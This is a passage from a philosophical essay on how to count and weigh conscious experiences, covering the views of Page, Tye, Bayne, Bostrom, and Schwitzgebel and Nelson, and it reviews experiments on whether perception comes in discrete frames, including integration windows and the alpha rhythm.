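Perhaps nobody could be like Ben. If every experience takes time, he could not exist. Even if experiences can be instantaneous, brain activity changes gradually, so if Ben's brain produces pain at one instant, the almost identical activity a nanosecond later should normally produce pain too. His pains would be isolated instants only if they required something very exact, such as the peak of a cycle of activity. If pain only required activity above some level below the peak, each pain would last for some time.

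Ben's case also looks different if time has smallest units, because each of his pains would then last for one unit. A commenter on Mogensen's online summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, defends such a view, in which the welfare of an experience is a sum over separate states that each last one unit of time. Mogensen replied that a single frame of experience might span many units. If the commenter is right, length is the number of units multiplied by their size, so ranking experiences by length or by number of units gives the same result. But Ben's 80 years of momentary pains would still add up to very little time, about 10⁻³³ seconds if the unit is the Planck time.

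We might instead count the experiences of minds like Ben's and measure those of minds like Anna's by length. This lets us compare different versions of Ben, but not Ben with Anna. To compare the two, we could add an exchange rate and let each isolated momentary pain count as, say, a hundredth of a second. But then shortening a pain could make it count as worse. If one of Ben's pains shrank from 20 milliseconds to 5 and then became instantaneous, its size would fall to 5 milliseconds and then rise to 10. A lower exchange rate would only make that rise smaller.

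Another proposal is to rank pains by length first and use number only to break ties. Twenty of Ben's pains are then worse than ten, because both have zero length. But a billionth of a second of Anna's pain is worse than any number of Ben's. If we extend the ranking to uncertain outcomes by comparing expected lengths first, a one-in-a-trillion chance of sparing Anna that billionth of a second would take priority over the certainty of sparing a trillion people like Ben a lifetime of pain.

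Counting pains also fails to break some ties that it should. Suppose that Anna has a second of continuous pain and then, after a gap, one momentary pain. The total length is still one second, and adding one to an uncountable infinity doesn't make it larger, so the ranking treats this as equal to the continuous second alone. We could add a rule that if one life contains all the pain in another plus more, it contains more pain. This would handle Anna's case, but it doesn't apply when each life contains pain that the other lacks. We would also have to add up the intensities of momentary pains instead of just counting them, because otherwise ten agonies would tie with ten itches.

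The tie-breaking rule is the best of these repairs, because it keeps the ordinary ranking by length and gives Ben's pains some importance. But it still gives Anna priority, which is hard to defend. Someone could avoid that by denying that there is any fact about how her pain compares with Ben's, but then they couldn't use amounts of pain to decide which of them to help.

### Page's weights

In *Mindless Sensationalism*, the physicist Don Page (2001) gives weights to experiences themselves instead of to the times at which they occur. By an experience he means everything that someone is aware of at once, such as the sight of the lamp, the hum of the room and an aching foot. He distinguishes experiences by their content, so two moments that felt exactly alike would be the same experience. His experiences are therefore very specific kinds, not tokens (individual occurrences), and he weights them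 instead of counting how often they occur.

If we could list all the possible experiences, each would have a weight of zero or more. But toothaches, for example, might differ by arbitrarily small degrees of pain. In that case a single experience can have weight zero while a set of them, such as all the experiences that include a toothache, has a positive weight. Similarly, Lebesgue measure assigns zero length to a single instant and a positive length to an interval of time.

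Page bases the weights on quantum theory, which represents the universe by a state and a collection of mathematical objects called operators. The state assigns each operator a number, its expectation value. Page postulates an "awareness operator" for each set of experiences, whose expectation value is the set's weight. He doesn't claim to know what these operators are, and presents the proposal as a framework to be completed.

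These definitions leave out time because Page doubts that time is fundamental. But in *Scientific and Philosophical Challenges to Theism* (2008), he suggests that for a single person in a world without quantum effects, the weight of a set of experiences might be roughly proportional to the time they take. If someone eats for 96 of their 960 waking minutes, eating has 10% of the day's weight. If there is also a 20% quantum probability that they fast all day, eating's share falls to 8%.

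Weight per minute might differ between kinds of mind. Page speculates that more intelligent brains have more weight per minute, which could explain why you find yourself a human although insects vastly outnumber humans. He also suggests that human brains may be much more efficient than machines at producing experience. Without knowing the awareness operators, we can't say how the weight of a fly's second or an emulation's second compares with that of a human's.

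Page uses the weights as probabilities, as if one experience were drawn at random with chances proportional to weight. Page then tests a theory by the probability it gives to drawing your present experience. If two theories seemed equally likely beforehand, and one makes your experience twice as probable as the other does, that theory is now twice as likely as the other. The draw is imaginary, and every experience with a positive weight really occurs.

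Page applies this reasoning to life after death. If an afterlife contained infinitely more weight than life before death, a random draw would almost never produce an experience like yours, so having one would be strong evidence against such an afterlife. He considers an endless afterlife that would avoid this conclusion because the weights of its infinitely many experiences shrink fast enough to have a finite total. For example, weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. He adds that the later experiences could still be more intense than ours, which treats intensity and weight as separate.

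### Could the weights be amounts of welfare?

Page holds that a toothache is equally painful whatever its weight, so weight can't be intensity. It could still work like duration, since a steady pain can feel the same from moment to moment whether it lasts a minute or an hour. Page offers an analogy in which God has His own time and keeps each experience in existence for a period equal to its weight. If we took the analogy seriously, we would multiply the badness of each experience by its weight and add up the results, much as the integral combines intensity with time.

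In *A Theological Argument for an Everett Multiverse* (2012), Page defines the total goodness of the world as pleasure minus suffering over all conscious experiences that occur, without mentioning weights. This fits badly with his framework, in which he expects almost every possible experience to have at least a tiny weight and so to occur. An unweighted total would include nearly every possible pleasure and pain whatever anyone did, so curing a toothache would hardly change it. Someone who accepts the framework and wants to compare outcomes therefore has good reason to use the weights.

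But weights that work as probabilities may not work as amounts. In *Consciousness and the Quantum* (2011), Page assumes that the weights of all experiences add up to one. Suppose a world contains only one experience, a toothache of badness 3. Its weight is one, so the weighted sum is 3. If twice as many people have exactly the same toothache, neither number changes. The calculation therefore gives the average badness of experience in that world, not the total amount. Page's 2001 version doesn't require the weights to add up to one, so the sum could grow with the number of sufferers, but it could also be infinite.

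We don't have reason to care more about someone just because they are more likely to be selected. Page imagines picking one of the six billion people alive at the beginning of 2001. If everyone is equally likely to be picked, the Queen of England's chance is slightly under two in ten billion, but it is much higher if people are weighted by how heavy their crowns are. Weighting her more heavily wouldn't make her headaches any worse. Page thinks that his weights, unlike those based on crowns, measure how real an experience is. If they do, then arguably a pain with more weight matters more, but the weights' usefulness as probabilities doesn't establish this.

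The same gap appears in a dispute about simulated minds. *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value* describes a program that offers its user a separate virtual computer for every number between, say, 0 and 10. The user can start a happy mind on each of them at once, while the hardware runs only one simulation for the whole range. If we count the minds the program appears to run, there are uncountably many. Measuring the length of the range instead doesn't help, because we could relabel it as 0 to 100 and calculate ten times as much happiness from the same hardware.

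One commenter replies that we are biological, so if we are typical of all minds, biological minds must have far more weight than simulated ones, and simulated minds may therefore matter less. Even if we aren't simulated, this argument supports only the claim that a random draw would rarely produce a simulated mind. That could be because such minds are rare or, as another commenter suggests, because they aren't conscious, and neither explanation would make the pain of a conscious simulation less bad.

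## One experience per waking period, or no exact number

We can avoid finding infinitely many experiences in a second by denying that experiences are ever that short. Tye, in *Consciousness and Persons* (2003), holds that humans' only experiences are whole streams of consciousness. He defines a stream as "a period of consciousness between one state of unconsciousness and the next" (quoted in Bayne, *Phenomenal Unity*, 2010). If you wake at seven and fall into a dreamless sleep at eleven, everything you see, feel and think in those sixteen hours belongs to one experience. The second at the lamp contains only a small part of it.

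### Why Tye counts only one

Tye begins with a single moment, in which a wine-taster sees the wine, smells it, tastes it and hears the glass ring as he flicks it. Tye holds that the taster has one experience, and that "his experience of the smell" is an incomplete description of it. Similarly, someone who suddenly wants a pint of beer with a ham sandwich has one desire, although it is true both that she wants a beer and that she wants a sandwich. Many philosophers would say instead that the taster has a separate experience for each sense, and would then ask what joins them. If the answer is a further experience, something has to join that one to the others, and so on without end. Tye avoids this regress because, on his view, there are no separate experiences to join.

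Tye still has to explain how the colour, the smell and the sound belong together in the taster's mind. Bayne's *Divided brains and unified phenomenology* explains that Tye treats this unity as a relation between the contents of consciousness, whereas standard accounts treat it as a relation between distinct experiences.

Tye extends the view from a moment to a whole day. When we think something through, we experience one thought as following another, so the thoughts are unified. "The toothache I had at noon" then describes a stretch of the day's experience, which isn't built out of such stretches. Tye calls them stages and compares them to parts of clouds and statues. A cloud contains many smaller collections of water droplets, but we don't call each collection a cloud. A lump of clay inside a statue isn't a second statue, even if a sculptor could have made one by cutting away the rest. In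 the same way, Tye counts a stretch of consciousness as an experience only if it isn't part of a longer stretch.

This makes the count depend on what happens later. If you had fainted at noon, your morning would have been a complete experience, but because you stayed awake, it was only a stage of a longer one. This is less troubling than the Two Rooms case, where a later explosion seemed to determine whether someone was conscious at all. You were conscious that morning either way, and fainting would have changed only when the experience ended.

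### Bayne's objections

Bayne points out that people ordinarily count several experiences in one day. If you have a headache in the morning and another in the evening, it is natural to say that you had two headache experiences. Tye can say that one experience had two headache stages, but Bayne replies that these stages are just experiences under another name.

He also doubts the comparison with clouds and statues. Those are objects, while experiences are events, and events often contain smaller events of the same kind. Battles and traffic jams can contain smaller ones, and *Hamlet* contains another play. Even a statue can have smaller statues as parts. So a toothache can be an experience even if it belongs to a longer stream.

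Bayne doesn't count the whole day as an experience either. He is interested in experiences that someone can have "all at once", so none lasts longer than a specious present. He distinguishes them by who has them, when they occur and what they are like. Tasting a strawberry can therefore involve an experience of sweetness and an experience of tanginess, both parts of a larger experience of the taste. If you see and feel an ant crawl across your arm, he thinks you have only one experience of its motion, because sight and touch present the same motion.

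His rule determines when two experiences are different, but not how many occur in a second of steady light. Experiences at different times count as different experiences, and he allows the times to be instants or brief periods. If we use every instant, or every brief period including overlapping ones, the count is infinite again. Bayne accepts that there may be no single right way to count. He compares the task to counting the objects in a room, which is harder than counting beans in a dish because we first have to decide whether a lamp and its bulb are one object or two.

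### Is there anything to divide?

Treanor's distinction between sitting in a chair and travelling around the world affects how plausible Tye's view is. If having a toothache is like sitting, every second of an hour's toothache is a complete case of toothache. Tye then has to deny that one such second is an experience merely because more consciousness surrounds it, even though it has everything a toothache needs. If having a toothache is a process like travelling or running, a short enough part of it isn't a toothache.

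Treanor also asks what it would be like if your hearing switched between a foghorn and a flatlining heart monitor every trillionth of a second. You surely wouldn't notice the switching. You couldn't hear mainly the foghorn, since each sound gets equal time, or a blend, since neither sound is a blend. You also couldn't hear nothing, because one of the sounds is always present in your hearing. Treanor concludes that the case is impossible and that experience has some minimum thickness, though he takes this to be a limit on how finely experience presents the world. Someone who thinks that very brief experiences can escape our notice will find the argument less convincing, since our inability to say what the case would be like might only show how slowly we introspect.

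Even if Treanor is right, his point supports only part of Tye's view. A nanosecond of running isn't a run, but ten minutes of an hour's run is. No month of a year-long trip around the world is itself a trip around the world, because such a trip has to return to where it started. A waking day would have to be like that trip to be indivisible in the way Tye proposes. But a day's consciousness has no endpoint it must reach, and a toothache that lasts from nine until ten seems complete long before bedtime.

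### The long pain and the short one

Mogensen gives an example of what goes wrong if we accept Tye's count and measure pain by the number of experiences. One person wakes in pain and suffers for eight hours before losing consciousness. Another wakes in the same pain but loses consciousness after one second. Each has had one experience, so eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. The eight hours would also be less bad than half a second of pain in a mind whose experience came in ten separate frames a second, because that mind would have five pains.

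Blackouts produce the opposite error. Suppose the first sufferer loses consciousness for the last second of every minute. Over eight hours this spares her eight minutes of pain, but it divides one experience into 480. If each experience counted equally, a doctor would have a strong reason to prevent the blackouts, even though she would then be in pain for longer.

Mogensen considers the possibility, which he regards as conjecture, that ordinary consciousness repeatedly switches off for moments too brief for us to notice. If this happened ten times a second, a sixteen-hour day would contain 576,000 experiences by Tye's way of counting, instead of one, and might feel exactly the same.

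Speed does not directly affect Tye's count. If the human, the fly and the emulation are all awake throughout the second at the lamp, each is partway through one experience. Over a day by the clock, the emulation lives through 1,000 simulated days. If it sleeps dreamlessly once in each of them, it has about 1,000 experiences while the human has one. If it never slept, it would also have one experience, even though it would be conscious for more simulated time than if it slept.

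A defender of Tye can reply that the number of experiences isn't meant to measure how much they matter. A long road and a short road are each one road, but the long one is more tiring to walk. We can measure the pain within Tye's single experience by its intensity and duration, so the eight-hour pain is far larger than the one-second pain, and the blackouts reduce the total, as they should.

I think this reply succeeds, but it means the count can't be used to compare lives. Someone who accepts it can't argue that a fast mind has more welfare because it has more experiences. They also can't treat the experience as the basic thing that is good or bad for someone, because a day with an hour of agony and an hour of delight is one experience. The value has to come from the stages of that experience, which then play the role that other philosophers give to experiences, and adding up the stages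 still requires choosing which clock to time them by. Tye's view is then only an account of why a person's consciousness is unified, which was its original purpose.

### When the number is indeterminate

Tye's rule gives a whole number only if it is always definite whether someone is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, challenge a similar assumption about conscious subjects, arguing that the number of subjects might not be a definite whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, as when someone tastes a cake, feels the warmth of tea and remembers his childhood all together.

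Part of their argument uses a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs. Two brains each support a conscious subject. A surgeon joins them one neural connection at a time, until they support a single subject. Either one particular connection reduces the number of subjects from two to one, or some stages have no definite whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it hard to believe that one tiny connection could make such a large difference. They make the same argument about a system that develops gradually from having no consciousness to being fully conscious.

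The argument depends on consciousness arising from something that can come in degrees. On global workspace theories, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether reaching 85% of those systems would be enough, and see no reason to expect a sharp boundary. They acknowledge that integrated information theory is an exception, because its mathematics always yields a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel objects that, on that theory, a tiny change in a system's structure could enormously change the number of subjects.

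Their argument also applies to experiences separated by a gap in time. Suppose Maria has a toothache, passes out for ten minutes and wakes still in pain. Tye would count two experiences. Imagine a series of similar cases in which she is slightly less deeply unconscious each time, until in the last she is only drowsy and the pain never stops. Tye would count one experience in that last case. If consciousness fades by degrees, somewhere in the series it should be indeterminate whether she was unconscious, and so whether she had two experiences or one.

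Someone who thinks that consciousness has no borderline cases will reject this. However faint we imagine Maria's pain, it seems to be there until it is gone, and we can't picture anything in between. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that trying to picture it is contradictory, because we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in. This answers the objection that we can't imagine borderline states, but it doesn't show that they exist. The argument for them still depends on how gradually the brain changes.

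Shortening Maria's blackout has a different effect from making it shallower. If she could be completely unconscious for a millisecond, or even a nanosecond, she would still have two experiences, and the number would fall to one only when the gap disappeared. Such a sudden change needn't be mysterious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson give the example of the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, which become a single set when we erase the 1 and the 4. In a real brain, though, consciousness probably couldn't stop and restart within a nanosecond, so very short gaps would be doubtful cases as well.

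The argument doesn't apply to a second of steady light, because nothing fades or merges during that second to create a borderline case. As with Feldman's intervals, the number of experiences there depends on how we choose to divide the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson separately acknowledge a similar difficulty, that there seems to be no one right way to divide a unified field of consciousness into pieces. In Maria's case, by contrast, the number is unsettled even though we have already chosen Tye's rule.

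Another of their examples gives a reason not to count every overlapping stretch, which is what made the count infinite earlier. In it, two alien brains share some tissue. If each has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a motor, they plausibly support two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot, it seems wrong to insist on two. Similarly, when one 100-millisecond stretch of toothache starts a millisecond after another, they share 99 milliseconds, so it seems just as wrong to treat them as two pains. The example leaves open which stretches to count instead.

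### Bostrom's fractions

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that the number of experiences can be a definite fraction. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than one. Otherwise, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if another brain was already in the same state. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible human brain state occurs somewhere, so on that view nobody could ever cause any pain.

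He then assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks what happens as one computer gradually becomes two. In one version, engineers duplicate its circuits a section at a time. Once a duplicated section is large enough to support some experience on its own, that part of the experience occurs twice. If they duplicate only the circuits needed for a toothache, there might be two toothaches and one view of the lamp, so each part of the experience still occurs a whole number of times.

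Bostrom's argument for fractional numbers of experiences involves computers with unreliable components. Computers contain simple parts called logic gates. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines gates that by their nature give the right output only 99% of the time. If a program needed 1,000 such steps, about one run in 23,000 would have no errors. A program for a mind would need vastly more steps, so a perfect run would be extraordinarily unlikely but still possible.

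Now suppose we make the computer's gates less and less reliable, and at each level of reliability consider only a run in which every output happens to be right. The computer goes through the same sequence of states every time. The series starts with an ordinary computer running the program and ends with one whose gates' outputs are random, whatever their inputs, and match only by chance. Bostrom thinks the first computer has the experience and the last does not, because the last isn't really running the program.

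He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. It can't disappear piece by piece either, since all the gates are equally unreliable and there is no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another. So he proposes that the quantity of the whole experience falls smoothly from one to zero while its character stays the same. A computer of intermediate reliability might produce 0.85 of an experience. Two computers that are only partly insulated from each other might produce between one and two experiences.

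A pain hurts just as much when its quantity falls from 1 to 0.3, but Bostrom says there is less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache instead of two. Like Page's weights, this quantity is separate from intensity. It is also separate from duration, because it measures how many copies of an experience exist, not how many experiences follow one another. A second of pain with a quantity of 0.3 would count as much as 0.3 seconds of the same pain with a quantity of 1. But if we count one experience per instant, the fraction makes no difference, because 0.3 times an uncountable infinity is just as large.

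The argument fails if a lucky run on random gates is conscious. Someone might say it is, because experience depends only on what actually happens in the machine. Every perfect run would then contain one full experience, however unreliable the gates. But they would have to accept that a collection of random devices could suffer merely because their outputs happened to match those of a mind. Bostrom also gives no formula for turning reliability into quantity. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who are open to fractional subjects, agree that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

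Bostrom considers saying instead that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer carries out the program. He suggests that fractions could then serve as a more precise replacement for our ordinary way of counting minds. But the two descriptions give different totals. If a computer produces exactly half an experience, the number is definite, and ten identical computers produce five. If it is indeterminate whether one computer produces an experience, the total for ten identical computers is either ten or zero, because wherever we set the threshold for producing an experience, either all of them meet it or none do.

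Suppose each of the ten computers is running a program for severe pain, and we can stop either these ten or six reliable computers running the same program. On the fractional view, we should stop the six, because they contain six pains and the ten contain five. On the indeterminate view, stopping the ten prevents either more pain than stopping the six or none at all, and no fact about the computers determines which.

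## Whether human perception comes in discrete frames

Experiences would be easier to count if the brain divided perception into discrete frames. Suppose the brain updates what a person perceives ten times a second and changes nothing in between. A second then contains ten updates. That number is a fact about the person, unlike the number of Feldman's intervals, which depends on how finely we divide the time.

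Buddhist philosophers proposed such a count long before anyone could test it. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, cites an estimate from the *Treasury of Abhidharma* of 65 moments in a finger snap and converts it to about 15 milliseconds per moment. This assumes that a snap takes a whole second. If it takes a fifth of a second, each moment lasts about 3 milliseconds and there are 325 per second.

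In the twentieth century, psychologists including John Stroud and Alan Allport developed the "perceptual moment" hypothesis, that the brain divides sensory input into successive chunks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)*, defenders of the hypothesis usually held that each chunk lasts about 100 milliseconds, which gives about ten a second. Most also held that two events in the same chunk look simultaneous, although Allport saw no reason why a chunk couldn't preserve the order of events within it.

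### Steps, holding and gaps

People who call perception discrete may mean only that its content changes in steps. They may also mean that a person keeps perceiving the old content until the new content arrives, as a clock with a jumping minute hand shows 9:14 until it shows 9:15. Or they may mean that consciousness switches off between updates. Perceptual frames are usually understood to change in steps and to last until the next frame arrives, with no gaps in consciousness between them.

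These claims imply different counts. If the brain updates ten times in a second and holds each update until the next, the person is conscious throughout that second. Tye would still count one experience, and someone who counts an experience at every instant would still count infinitely many. Only a count of successive contents would give ten. If consciousness instead switches off between updates, Tye's rule gives ten experiences.

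The amount of experience also differs. Frames that each last until the next one begins add up to a full second of experience, while flashes with gaps between them add up to less, as with Ben's bursts of pain.

### Wheels, flashes and coloured discs

In films, the wheels of a moving wagon sometimes seem to turn backwards. Suppose the spokes are 20 degrees apart and the wheel turns 18 degrees between one frame and the next. Each spoke then appears 2 degrees short of where the spoke ahead of it was, so the wheel seems to turn slowly backwards. People sometimes see real wheels do this in continuous light, and some researchers concluded that the visual system, like a camera, takes discrete samples.

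Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) note in *Time Slices* that the illusion could instead come from rivalry, in which competing interpretations of the motion alternately dominate. Kline and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2004. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they allowed that perception might come in units but found "little meaningful evidence in support of it". Herzog and his co-authors think conscious perception is discrete, but they don't rely on the illusion as evidence because it may reveal only a rhythm in unconscious processing.

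Another argument for discrete frames is that two discs appearing within about 40 milliseconds of each other often seem to appear together, as if both had fallen into one frame. Frames of that length would give 25 a second. But a flash lasting one millisecond can remain visible for 100 to 400 milliseconds, so the first disc may still be visible when the second arrives. Simple snapshots also don't easily explain why people can see apparent motion between stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart, since a camera taking a picture every 40 milliseconds would usually miss the difference.

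The psychologist Robert Efron tested whether perceptions last for whole numbers of frames. If they do, gradually lengthening a sound or a light should make its perceived duration jump from one value to the next. He found that perceptions have a minimum duration, somewhere between 120 and 240 milliseconds for vision, but that above this minimum, duration increased smoothly.

Herzog and colleagues propose a two-stage model to deal with these difficulties. In their model, the brain first analyses visual input unconsciously and with fine timing. When the analysis settles on a stable interpretation, all the features of an object become conscious together. Duration is one of those features, and the brain records it much as it records colour. A person can therefore perceive a flash as lasting 50 milliseconds without the perception itself lasting that long. The model is also compatible with Efron's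 result, since a recorded duration can take any value even if percepts arrive in steps.

Motion can work in the same way. Christof Koch suggests that each snapshot has motion "painted onto" it, so seeing a ball move doesn't require anything in the experience to move. Some independent evidence suggests that the brain processes motion separately from other features. A patient known as L.M., who had lost the ability to see movement, could recognise a car but couldn't judge its speed, and tea looked frozen as she poured it. If ordinary vision also comes in steps, it must supply the impression of motion that hers lacked.

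Herzog and his co-authors consider the colour phi illusion one of the most striking cases against continuous perception. Experimenters show a disc of one colour and then quickly show a disc of another colour somewhere else. Observers see a single disc move from the first place to the second and change colour on the way. The brain has no information about the second colour until the second disc appears, so it must construct the middle of the movement afterwards. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* describes how discrete perception would explain this if observers perceived nothing before the second disc appeared, since the brain could then put the whole event together unconsciously and present it all at once.

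But the explanations that Dainton and Grush gave of the cutaneous rabbit could also explain this illusion. The person's experience might be delayed until the second disc has appeared, or they might see two separate discs and immediately misremember them as one moving disc. The illusion shows that what we report of one moment can depend on what happens later, but not that our experience changes in steps.

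Defenders of continuous perception often propose a sliding window, in which perception at each instant draws on a short stretch of recent input, like a moving average of the temperature. Herzog and his co-authors reply that when a green disc immediately replaces a red one, the two fuse and observers see one yellow disc, whereas a moving average would pass from red through yellow to green. In *Building perception block by block*, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) likewise argue, against a critique by Fekete and colleagues, that simple sliding windows can't explain apparent motion.

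*Conscious active inference II* (2025) adds an objection from backward masking, in which a later stimulus prevents people from seeing an earlier one. It argues that on a sliding-window view, people should see the earlier stimulus as soon as its signal gets through. This is a good objection to a window that delivers its contents immediately, but a continuous stream that lags behind events could leave out the earlier stimulus. The paper also defends the theory that consciousness depends on quantum events inside neurons, which is at least as disputed as perceptual frames.

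An experiment with magnetic stimulation provides evidence that conscious perception can be delayed for a long time. Observers saw two short lines, broken in opposite directions, within 60 milliseconds, and perceived a single fused line. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain could change which line dominated, even 400 milliseconds after the lines. Herzog and his co-authors infer that the conscious percept can't have formed before then. On Grush's approach, however, the pulse might have altered the memory of a percept that had already occurred.

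### Broken lines and half-second windows

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, provide the most direct evidence that perception comes in discrete steps. They showed observers a vertical line for 20 milliseconds, followed by pairs of lines, one on each side of it, with each pair further out than the last. Observers see two streams of lines spreading from the centre, but they don't see the first line.

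If the lower half of the first line is shifted slightly left or right of the upper half, the stream seems to have the same offset, even though the later lines are straight. If a later line has an opposite offset, the two cancel. The experimenters adjusted the offsets so that observers identified each one correctly about 75% of the time when it appeared alone. A score near 50% for a pair of opposite offsets therefore meant the two had merged.

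Ten observers took part in the first experiment. When the second offset came 290 milliseconds after the first, nobody could report the first separately, even after the experimenters had explained the display and asked for that offset alone. At 450 milliseconds, about half could. At 570 milliseconds, the offsets no longer merged.

The next experiment tested whether offsets merge simply because they are close together in time. It used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, with the middle one opposite to the other two. Observers couldn't separate the offsets at 0 and 330, but they could report the one at 490. Closeness can't explain this, because the middle offset merged with the first, 330 milliseconds away, and not with the last, only 160 milliseconds away. It looks as though a window closed between 330 and 490 milliseconds.

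Two further experiments tested when a window opens and what follows it. In the first, the first line was straight and opposite offsets appeared at 330 and 490 milliseconds. Observers could report both offsets, so the window seems to open when the lines first appear, not at the first offset. In the second, which used a longer display, three offsets before 450 milliseconds merged with one another, as did three after it, but the two groups stayed separate.

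Each analysis included only eight to ten observers, although the effects were large and several control experiments gave similar results. In the three-offset experiment, the researchers excluded two of the eleven people they tested because their answers didn't show the expected window. This was reasonable, since the test only made sense for people who had such a window, but it means the experiment can't show that everyone has one.

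A window of 450 milliseconds gives about 2.2 frames a second. Someone whose window lasted 290 milliseconds would have about 3.4. These rates are much lower than von Baer's six moments a second, and far lower than the Abhidharma figure.

It isn't clear that these findings about integration windows apply to a second of steady lamplight. In the experiments, the first window opened when the display began, and Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues say it is still unknown how windows start in natural conditions. Herzog and his co-authors expect percepts to come at irregular intervals, whenever the brain's analysis settles. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration* (2023), a follow-up with the same kind of display, attributed the length of integration to how much processing the brain has to do. If so, a second of watching football might contain a different number of frames from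 a second of watching a wall.

The merging also stays within one stream of lines, so the windows may belong to particular objects rather than to the whole visual field. Two objects that appeared 200 milliseconds apart might then each have their own series of windows, and there would be no single series to count.

### The alpha rhythm

The alpha rhythm is an oscillation in the brain's electrical activity at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, strongest towards the back of the head. If each cycle is a frame, a person has about 8 to 12 frames a second, each lasting about 83 to 125 milliseconds. The rhythm is slightly faster in some people than in others, so this hypothesis predicts that people with faster rhythms are better at telling apart events in quick succession.

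Samaha and Postle found that people with faster alpha rhythms could see two flashes as separate at shorter intervals than people with slower ones, and other researchers have replicated the result. *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception* reports a similar link for an illusion in which one flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. People with longer alpha cycles saw the illusory second flash at longer gaps between the beeps. The correlation was 0.697, so differences in cycle length accounted for about half of the variation in the gap length that produced the illusion.

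A correlation might arise because some brains are faster in many ways. Researchers test whether alpha itself is the cause by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp to speed up or slow down the rhythm. In the flash-and-beep experiment, stimulating people at their own alpha frequency, or at 2 Hz above or below it, changed the range of gaps that produced the illusion.

Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, applied the method to duration. They first measured the alpha frequency of 18 people, who then learned an interval of 600 milliseconds and made judgements about visual stimuli. The stimulation shifted their perception of time. This fits the idea that the brain times events by counting alpha cycles, since 600 milliseconds contains six cycles at 10 Hz but 7.2 at 12 Hz. But the brain could use alpha as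 a clock without each cycle producing a separate experience.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp is also an unreliable way to change the alpha rhythm. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* describes an experiment by Minami and Amano on a pattern that seems to jitter at about a person's alpha frequency. The jitter seemed faster with stimulation 1 Hz above that frequency and slower with stimulation 1 Hz below it, but recordings showed that the current had changed the rhythm in only 6 of the 12 participants.

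*Temporal binding window and sense of agency are related processes* found that people joined events over a shorter interval under electrical stimulation at 14 Hz than at 8 Hz. The study didn't apply the current to another part of the head for comparison, so it can't rule out an effect of stimulating nerves in the skin. *The Effect of Alpha tACS on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception* acknowledges the same weakness, and also used 10 Hz for everyone instead of matching the frequency to each person's rhythm.

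Recent results are mixed. In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people several tests of visual duration, such as judging which of two stimuli lasted longer. Alpha frequency predicted how sensitive they were to differences in duration. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) examined illusions in which motion changes where something appears to be. It found no evidence that alpha frequency underlies them, although it accepts the link between alpha and the ability to tell flashes apart.

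Alpha also has effects with no obvious connection to frames. According to the review *The alpha rhythm* (2026), faint stimuli are harder to detect when alpha activity at the back of the brain is stronger, apparently because alpha inhibits processing there. This effect depends on the rhythm's strength, not its frequency, and could make perception strengthen and weaken without dividing it into frames.

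Even a perfect correlation between alpha frequency and the ability to separate flashes wouldn't show that perception comes in frames. Someone with sharper eyes can separate lines that are closer together, but this doesn't show that she sees in pixels. A rate of about ten frames a second also conflicts with the half-second windows, unless the frames and windows belong to different stages of processing. Herzog and his co-authors would assign rhythms like alpha to unconscious processing. On their view, the brain might sample its input ten times a second while the person has only two or three conscious percepts in that time.

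### What the experiments can't tell apart

The line experiments support the claim that content changes in steps, at least for one feature of one kind of display. Neither they nor the alpha studies help us tell whether a percept stays in place until the next one arrives or lasts only a moment, with nothing perceived until the next. Herzog and colleagues think no experiment can determine this.

People's reports can't establish whether consciousness has gaps between frames, because people report the outcome of the brain's analysis. If consciousness switched off for 60 milliseconds, they would experience no darkness or silence to mention afterwards. A brain recording might show activity falling and rising ten times a second, but we would also need to know how much activity consciousness requires. *The Neurobiological Basis of the Conundrum of Self-continuity* describes consciousness as a chain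 of moments with gaps between them as part of a hypothesis, but the experiments on frames provide no evidence for the gaps.

In *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (2018), Peter White doubted that researchers could establish even the weaker claims. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* cites his complaint that nobody knows what a convincing demonstration of frames would look like. According to *Consciousness Without Content*, other critics argue that the supposed evidence for discrete perception fits continuous models equally well. They also argue that researchers sometimes confuse how long a stimulus must last to become conscious with how long the experience of it lasts.

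The second criticism applies to many attempts to turn laboratory results into counts. If a person needs 30 milliseconds between two flashes to see which came first, that interval measures how finely she can order events. It doesn't show that she has 33 experiences a second, because each flash may remain visible for several times that long.

White's criticism is harder to apply to the three-offset experiment, because a continuous window of fixed length would have produced a different result. But the experiment shows only that the brain combines offsets in batches. The observer's experience of the spreading lines could still have been continuous, with the brain assigning the offset to them in a single step.

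### When the senses are out of step

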